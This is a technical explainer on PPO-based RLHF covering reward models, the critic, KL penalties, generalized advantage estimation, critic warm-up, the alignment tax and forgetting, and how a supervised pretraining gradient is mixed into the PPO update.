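# Supervised Gradients and Critic Warm-up in PPO-based RLHF

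## The RLHF pipeline and the PPO update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to get higher scores from that network. The classic version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last step. PPO makes a token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if it led to a better score than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one, while limiting the incentive for large changes in probability.

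The language model can gain reward while losing abilities that the reward does not measure, such as reading comprehension or translation. PPO also compares the reward with a prediction from another network, the critic, to determine whether a response was better than expected. If the critic has not learned to predict reward, the first updates can make the language model worse.

A supervised gradient addresses the first problem by adding a push towards predicting ordinary text or human-written demonstrations to each PPO update. Critic warm-up addresses the second by training the critic for a while before updating the language model. Both techniques change the same training loop, so they are hard to understand without knowing how it works.

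### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a vast amount of internet text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no special tendency to do what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It applies the same prediction loss to example responses of the kind the developers want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. Their finished models, InstructGPT, are the reference point for most later work on RLHF.

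Next comes the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair gives one training example. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

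Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs no human labels beyond those used to train the reward model. The InstructGPT run used about 31,000 prompts and 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one sampled response with its score.

### The four networks

A PPO run keeps four networks at hand, and only two of them learn.

| Network | Output | Trained during PPO? | Usual starting weights |
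|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | a probability for every possible next token | yes | the SFT model |
| Reference model | the same | no | the SFT model |
| Reward model | one score for a finished response | no | a language model already trained on human comparisons |
| Critic (value model) | at each token, a prediction of the reward to come | yes | the reward model, or the SFT model with a new output layer |

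The policy is the model that developers want to produce. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used to measure how much the policy has changed.

The critic is a language model whose usual output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model. Lambert explains in *RL Implementation & Practice* that the critic's predictions then begin near actual rewards. This holds at least for finished responses, which the reward model learned to score. The alternative Lambert lists, starting from the SFT model with a random output layer, takes fewer resources but makes early training less stable.

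Running four networks takes a lot of memory. Lambert puts each 7-billion-parameter network at about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, so four take about 56 gigabytes before counting the extra memory needed for training. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), though it need not be. Ouyang and colleagues paired a 6-billion-parameter critic with policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a critic.

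### Text generation as a series of choices

PPO comes from fields like robot control and video games, where an agent acts, the environment changes in response, and rewards arrive over time. RLHF applies PPO to text by treating each token as an action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $y_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with $y_t$ appended. The environment is deterministic. The reward model gives one score, after the final token.

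One could also treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this view with the token-level view. PPO with a critic takes the token-level view, because the critic makes a separate prediction at every position. Classical reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Nearly all RLHF work sets $\gamma = 1$, because the score belongs to the response as a whole and there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit. The formulas below therefore omit $\gamma$.

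### One prompt through one update

Suppose the policy answers a prompt $x$ with three tokens. Real responses have hundreds or thousands, but the arithmetic is the same. For each token, the training program stores the probability that the policy gave it, the probability that the reference model gives it, and the critic's prediction before it. The reward model gives the finished response $y$ a score $R(x,y)$.

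**Penalty.** The program then turns one score into a reward for every token by subtracting a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ):

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (InstructGPT used 0.02). The penalty slightly lowers the reward for tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and slightly raises it for tokens that are less likely. The expected penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

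If a three-token response has a score of 1, and the policy gave the first token about 2.7 times the reference model's probability (a log-ratio of 1) and the other two the same probability as the reference model, the rewards are −0.02, 0 and 1.

**Advantages.** The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. Nobody knows the true value, so PPO estimates it from the critic. The building block is the temporal-difference error,

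$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. In words: the reward just received, plus the new prediction, minus the old one. If the prediction jumps after a token, the token looks good.

A single $\delta$ leans heavily on the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed summing the errors from the current token onwards, with weights that shrink:

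$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own $\delta$ survives. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving all the reward actually received from token $t$ onwards, minus $V(s_t)$. If the critic in the three-token example predicted 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the numbers are these:

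| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 (equal to $\delta_t$) | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda = 0$, PPO will make the second token less likely, only because the critic's prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.6 after it. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO will make it more likely, because the response received a reward of 1, which is higher than the critic's prediction of 0.7.

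Schulman and colleagues showed that $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias into the policy gradient, however wrong the critic is, but the advantage estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later token. Setting $\lambda = 0$ typically makes the estimate much less noisy, but biased unless the critic is correct. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and critic errors can still bias the policy update at that setting.

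**Policy update.** For each token, let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability under the policy's current weights $\theta$ divided by the probability when the token was sampled:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

It starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had the policy maximise

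$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the clipped term stops growing, the minimum selects it, and the gradient for that token is zero: there is nothing more to gain from raising its probability.

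Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose updates on other tokens have lowered this good token's ratio to 0.7. Clipping alone would hold the term at 0.8, where it has no gradient to raise the token's probability. The minimum selects the unclipped 0.7 instead, so the gradient remains and the update raises the probability. The same applies in reverse for negative advantages.

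Clipping removes the gradient from a token's own loss term that would push its ratio further, but updates for other tokens can still move the ratio past 1.2.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the 2017 paper reported an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The policies were tiny networks learning from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a language model that is already competent. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch of responses. The ratio is then exactly 1, so clipping never acts, and the KL penalty restrains the policy instead. InstructGPT made a single pass over each batch of 512 responses but split it into eight minibatches, so the ratio could differ from 1 from the second minibatch on.

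The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the current policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses, while the KL penalty compares it with the policy from before reinforcement learning began. A policy can therefore take small steps on each batch and still move far from the original policy. A run that uses a supervised gradient combines it with the PPO gradient just before updating the policy's weights.

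**Critic update.** The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared error

$$L^{V}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights and $V_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction stored at sampling time. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, the targets are 0.98, 1 and 1, which is simply the reward that did arrive from each point on. At lower values of $\lambda$ the targets contain some of the critic's own earlier predictions, so a bad critic is partly learning from itself.

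The critic's job is hard even with clean targets. As *DeepSeekMath* notes, the reward model usually scores only the last token, yet the critic has to be accurate at every token. Some implementations save memory by letting the policy and critic share most of their weights, with a separate output layer for each. The critic's loss then also changes the policy's weights directly.

With both networks updated, the new policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the loop starts again on fresh prompts.

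### Doing without a critic

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. A response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage.

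Critics are still used, even though GRPO became very popular for training models to reason. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which took more than 300 tool calls. One batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments. They sampled only one attempt per task, so there was no group to average and the critic was the only baseline available.

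### What "warm-up" means

Training recipes use the word "warm-up" for procedures that have little to do with one another.

*Critic warm-up* means training the critic while keeping the policy fixed. *EVPO* (2026), for instance, does this for 200 steps, sampling responses and training the critic as in full PPO but setting the policy's gradient to zero.

*Learning-rate warm-up* starts the optimizer with small steps and gradually increases them to full size. Ouyang and colleagues started at a tenth of the peak rate and reached the peak over the first 10 iterations of reinforcement learning. The policy still moves slowly during those iterations, in whatever direction the critic's estimates push it, unless something else holds it fixed.

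An SFT stage before reinforcement learning is sometimes also called warm-up. It improves the policy's starting point, but on its own it does not train the critic to predict reward.

A single run can include all of these. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the policy and critic both start from an SFT model's weights, the critic trains alone for the first 30 steps, and the learning rate takes 10 steps to reach its constant value. The term "cold start" is also ambiguous. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses it for a run with no critic warm-up, while *EVPO* uses it for a different remedy, which replaces the critic's predictions with the batch's average reward for the first 25 or 50 steps.

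## Why RLHF can weaken abilities it does not reward

Researchers call the performance that a model loses on other tasks during alignment training the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the difference between two scores on a broad set of tests:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pretrained model's weights and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the weights after alignment training. A positive tax means the model got worse. Because this definition starts from the pretrained model, it also counts anything lost during SFT. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, one has to start from the SFT model, as Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, did.

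### The objective covers only the training prompts

Leaving out the clipping, PPO in RLHF tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

which is how Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the standard objective. The important symbol is $p$, the distribution of training prompts. Two policies that answer those prompts identically have the same $J$, even if one of them can translate French and the other cannot.

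This would be harmless if the model kept its French in a separate set of weights. But every task uses the same weights, so an update that improves chat responses also changes translations. Suppose one step moves the weights by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $J$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on some other task then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx \eta\, g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{other}}.$$

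The other task gets worse if the two gradients point in similar directions, improves if they point in opposite directions, and hardly changes if they are perpendicular. Nothing in $J$ controls which of these happens.

The damage can be very uneven across tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured performance on three tasks after training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Over eight runs, the average score changed by −0.55 on an extraction task, −3.52 on a JSON task and −30.16 on a "router" task. The change on extraction was too small to distinguish from no change. The preference data did not directly cover extraction either, so lack of coverage alone does not predict damage.

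### Where the KL penalty applies

The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but it is also an average over $p$. The training program computes it on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly penalise changes in behaviour elsewhere. It still gives some indirect protection because it restrains changes to the shared weights. In their PPO runs, Lin and colleagues found that a larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat.

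Even on the training prompts, the penalty also does little to stop the policy from dropping many of the reference model's responses. Suppose the policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Each remaining response becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty is 0.014 units of reward. If the policy keeps responses that make up only 1% of the reference model's probability, the penalty is still only about 0.09.

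This is because the divergence is an average over the policy's current responses, which leaves out any it has stopped giving. If the average were over the reference model's responses instead, dropping any of them completely would make the divergence infinite.

### Reward errors and narrower outputs

A reward model only approximates human judgement. It may, for example, slightly overrate long answers or a particular polite tone. Such errors matter more the longer the policy trains against the reward model.

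The policy that maximises $J$ has a known form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use in their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, and let the reward model score one of them 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy gives that response $e^5$, or about 148, times the probability of the other. If the 0.1 came from a mistaken taste for long answers, the optimal policy almost always gives the long answer. Real runs stop well before the optimum, but this is the direction in which they move.

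*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of outputs. It describes this collapse as inherent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, arguing that the method can only specify a target with a single peak. This is not strictly true, because two responses with exactly equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. But a learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, and a small $\beta$ turns slight differences in reward into large changes in those odds.

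Narrowing can end in complete failure. Lin and colleagues found that PPO runs with a KL coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. Typically, the model suddenly refused to answer prompts or wrote incomplete sentences. Besides reward errors, noisy advantage estimates can also push the policy away from its starting point.

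### How abilities changed as reward rose

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse on public benchmarks during RLHF. Lin and colleagues later tracked this kind of decline over the course of training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on conversations from the ShareGPT dataset, then trained it for higher reward using human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

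The main runs used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each of 10 iterations, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring response to each prompt with an ordinary SFT loss. The next iteration started from the updated model.

| Ability | Tests | Measure | Change as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | WMT 2014, French to English | BLEU (overlap with reference translations) | fell throughout |
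| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | F1 (overlap with the correct answer) | fell throughout |
| Common sense | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE, PIQA | accuracy | rose, then fell |

The common-sense result means that a single run can show a gain or a loss, depending on when it is measured. It also rules out the simplest account, that reinforcement learning steadily erases every ability its prompts don't cover. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that the early iterations made the model better at answering questions in general, while later ones mostly fitted it to the quirks of that reward model.

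### Forgetting in games and robotics

Reinforcement learning can also destroy useful skills in games and robotics, where the loss is easier to see. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that lose pretrained skills before they can use them. They divided each task into "close" situations, which the agent meets from the beginning, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after getting through the close ones. Practising the close situations changes the agent's shared weights, which makes its behaviour in the far ones worse.

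Forgetting can happen in at least two ways. In a *state coverage gap*, the agent starts out good at the later part of a task but has never learned the earlier part. For example, a robot that can already pick up objects may need to open a drawer first, and it forgets how to pick them up while learning to open the drawer. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the agent has learned to imitate an expert and is decent at the whole task, but its small mistakes add up, so it rarely reaches the later parts. It then forgets the later skills while correcting its early mistakes.

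The second problem appears in NetHack, a game set in a large, randomly generated dungeon. The starting agent, which had learned from 115 billion steps of play by a rule-based bot, scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning with a version of PPO made the agent worse, and it did not recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a loss that kept the agent close to its pretrained behaviour, it scored over 10,000, double the previous record for a neural network in that setting.

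Two versions of this loss are relevant to RLHF:

- *Kickstarting* penalises differences from the pretrained agent in the situations that the current agent visits.
- *Behavioural cloning* penalises differences on a fixed store of situations from the pretraining data.

Kickstarting got the best overall score in NetHack. But it did poorly at preserving the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because at first the agent never got there. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on stored examples of the puzzle. On a robot task with four stages, the agent completed all four 80% of the time with behavioural cloning, while ordinary fine-tuning did about as badly as training from scratch. Kickstarting failed completely on that task because it also held the agent to its pretrained behaviour in the early stages, which the agent hadn't learned before fine-tuning.

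RLHF's KL penalty resembles kickstarting because both cover only what the current policy does, although their divergences run in opposite directions. A supervised gradient on old text is closer to behavioural cloning. The analogy is limited because these networks all had fewer than a billion parameters and each learned a single task. On the other hand, a game-playing agent may eventually reach the far situations and relearn them, while a model has no such opportunity in an RLHF run whose prompts never ask for translation.

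### Lost abilities and changed habits

A model's benchmark score can fall even if the model keeps the ability being tested. Suppose the correct answer to a reading question is "1066". A model that replies "1066" gets an F1 score of 1. A model that replies "It happened in 1066" has read the passage just as well, but its F1 score is 0.4 because only one of its four words matches the answer. Some of the decline that Lin and colleagues measured in reading comprehension could come from wordier answers. Refusals and changes of format can have the same effect.

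The easiest way to check whether an ability has been lost is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the model more careful instructions or including a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). If the score recovers, the ability was still there. The guide also suggests running the base model on the failing task, and diagnosing forgetting if the base model succeeds where the fine-tuned model fails completely. This test is much weaker, because a fine-tuned model that knows the answer but refuses to give it would produce the same result.

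If prompting fails, one can retrain the model briefly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then on a second, saving copies along the way. It then retrained each copy for one epoch on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. A model that had really lost the knowledge should score close to zero, since the retraining did not include the tested half. Copies saved during the first 150 steps of the second task scored almost 100%, and the copy saved at the end scored 96%.

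According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), reversing such hidden forgetting typically takes 50 to 100 examples and one to three epochs. Reversing real loss takes extensive retraining on the full data. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes from similar evidence that one accuracy score cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

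The results of brief retraining are easier to interpret for facts than for skills, because learning one fact does not teach a model another. A hundred translation examples might restore French the model once knew or teach it a little new French, so a fair test also needs a comparison model that never had the skill. These experiments also come from general work on continual learning, not from models trained with PPO against a reward model.

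Whether an ability is hidden or lost makes little difference to someone using the model with ordinary prompts, but it affects the choice of remedy. A small amount of supervised training might be enough to bring back a hidden ability, whereas the model has to relearn a lost one.

### Reinforcement learning often forgets less than SFT

Two papers from 2025 seem to contradict all this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

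Training settings could distort this comparison, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on new and old tasks. With GRPO, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly unchanged as the new task improved. With SFT, it fell substantially, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured the drop on the other two tasks, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety benchmarks. The SFT examples came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The results for the two largest models, in percentage points, were these:

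| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

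A negative drop is an improvement. The study also used a chat benchmark that measures how often a model's response beats GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 41.6% before training on the arithmetic puzzles, 42.0% after training on them with reinforcement learning, and 0.0% after SFT. It seems more likely that the SFT model had started to treat every request like a puzzle than that two epochs had erased everything it knew about conversation, but the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

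Both papers attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, meaning responses that the current policy generated. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30% of the time, correctly in another wording 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and leaves the rest in proportion, the two wordings end up at 75% and 25%. If all the SFT demonstrations use the second wording, SFT instead pushes that wording towards 100%. Once it reaches 100%, both models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 with reinforcement learning and 2.30 with SFT.

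Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under suitable conditions, and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect-scoring policy closest to its starting point in KL divergence. They also tested whether learning from wrong answers could instead explain the result. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

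Chen and colleagues ruled out other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT still caused severe forgetting when it used responses the model had generated before training, but little or none when the model generated new responses at the start of each epoch.

The papers report different results on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means divergence explained about 27% of the variation, and in one comparison the model with three times the divergence forgot slightly less. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise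 may account for part of the gap.

Divergence in outputs may also not reflect changes inside the network. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after each kind of training. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its original circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

### Why both findings can hold

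Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT when a model learns a new task, and the model can still lose abilities between the start and end of an RLHF stage. In the table above, Llama lost 3.4 points elsewhere when trained on IFEval with GRPO, compared with 27.8 when trained with SFT.

The 2025 experiments also differed from RLHF in their rewards, because a program marked each answer right or wrong. Many policies can get a perfect score on such a task, so there is often one close to the starting point. Once the policy answers a question correctly every time, it has nothing left to gain from that question. A learned reward model gives graded scores, and the policy can nearly always find a response that scores a little higher. The proof in *RL's Razor* does not cover this case. The closest policy with the maximum score might be very far from the starting point, and the policy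 picks up the reward model's errors on the way there.

In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues modelled old and new knowledge as two bell curves and moved one of them to fit a new target. Reinforcement learning left the old curve almost intact when the target was nearby, but began to damage it as they moved the target further away.

On-policy data is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues used rejection sampling to train their model on its own fresh responses, and it still got worse at translation and reading. Their method closely resembles the repeated SFT that caused little or no forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. The learned reward is an obvious possible cause of the difference, but the models, prompts and tests also differed, and neither paper varied these one at a time.

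None of this counts against adding a supervised gradient on pretraining text, which repeats old material, because SFT in both 2025 papers meant training on demonstrations of a *new* task. The warning is more relevant to a supervised gradient on demonstrations, since demonstrations in an unfamiliar style could pull the policy away from where it started.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent results are mixed, partly because they measure different things. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss in instruction following, measured by IFEval, in reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found a 30-point loss on one task, but this was after DPO. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* cites a 2026 finding that base models beat their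 aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. That comparison combines the effects of every stage after pretraining.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a reinforcement-learning data mix with data meant to teach beneficial traits. The resulting model scored higher than one from an ordinary run with the same amount of compute on graduate-level science (0.762 against 0.715), competition mathematics (0.710 against 0.662) and software engineering (0.305 against 0.234). Adding alignment data apparently does not have to weaken these abilities. But both models had gone through reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot show whether that stage itself weakened their abilities. None of these four papers isolates the effect of PPO with a learned reward model on a current model.

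Abilities learned through reinforcement learning can also weaken. Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to train a Mistral model and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved further from their starting points. At a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in every model, although the larger models generally forgot less.

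## How a supervised gradient is added to the PPO update

The standard RLHF objective covers only the training prompts, so the simplest remedy is to add a term that covers something else. Ouyang and colleagues added the log-probability that the policy gives to fixed text:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

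Here $D$ is a collection of text, $z$ is a passage from it, and $\gamma$ is the *mixing coefficient* (not the discount factor, which usually has the same symbol). At $\gamma = 0$ the objective is ordinary RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues took their passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and called the method PPO-ptx. To use demonstrations instead, one replaces $\log \pi_\theta(z)$ with $\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, the log-probability of a written response given its prompt.

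The new term is the pretraining objective. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so raising it means predicting the next token better. Computing the term requires no sampled responses or reward model.

### Both gradients have the same form

The gradient of the new term is easy, because $\theta$ appears only inside the logarithm:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})\Big]$$

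The reward term takes more work, because changing $\theta$ also changes which responses the policy gives. Write $f(y)$ for the reward minus the KL penalty. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, f(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta f(y)\Big].$$

Only the penalty makes $f$ depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla f(y) = -\beta\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because $\sum_y \pi\,\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_y \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. What remains is the average of $f(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline such as the critic's prediction leaves the average gradient unchanged, which is why an advantage can replace the raw reward. Token by token, the full gradient is

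$$\nabla J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})\Big].$$

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) derives the same kind of sum for demonstrations and expresses GRPO and several newer algorithms in the same form.

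Both parts are weighted sums of $\nabla \log \pi$, the direction that makes a token more likely. Their difference is easier to see in the *logits*, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Let $\pi_j$ be the policy's probability for token $j$, $A_j$ the token's advantage, and $q_j$ how often the fixed text continues with that token.

| | PPO gradient | Supervised gradient |
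|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tokens | the policy | usually people |
| Weight on each token | its advantage, positive or negative | $\gamma$, always positive |
| Average push on the logit of token $j$ | $\pi_j A_j$ | $\gamma\,(q_j - \pi_j)$ |

Suppose the text continues with a certain French word 20% of the time, while the policy gives that word a probability of 1%. With $\gamma = 1$, the supervised push is 0.19, while PPO's average push is only 0.01 even if the word has an advantage of 1. If the policy never samples the word, PPO cannot bring it back. In *CGL*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used similar expressions to explain why supervised training revived correct actions that their phone-operating agents had almost stopped trying, while GRPO mostly strengthened actions that were already likely.

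The supervised gradient shrinks to zero as the policy's probabilities approach those of the text, even though the weight $\gamma$ stays constant.

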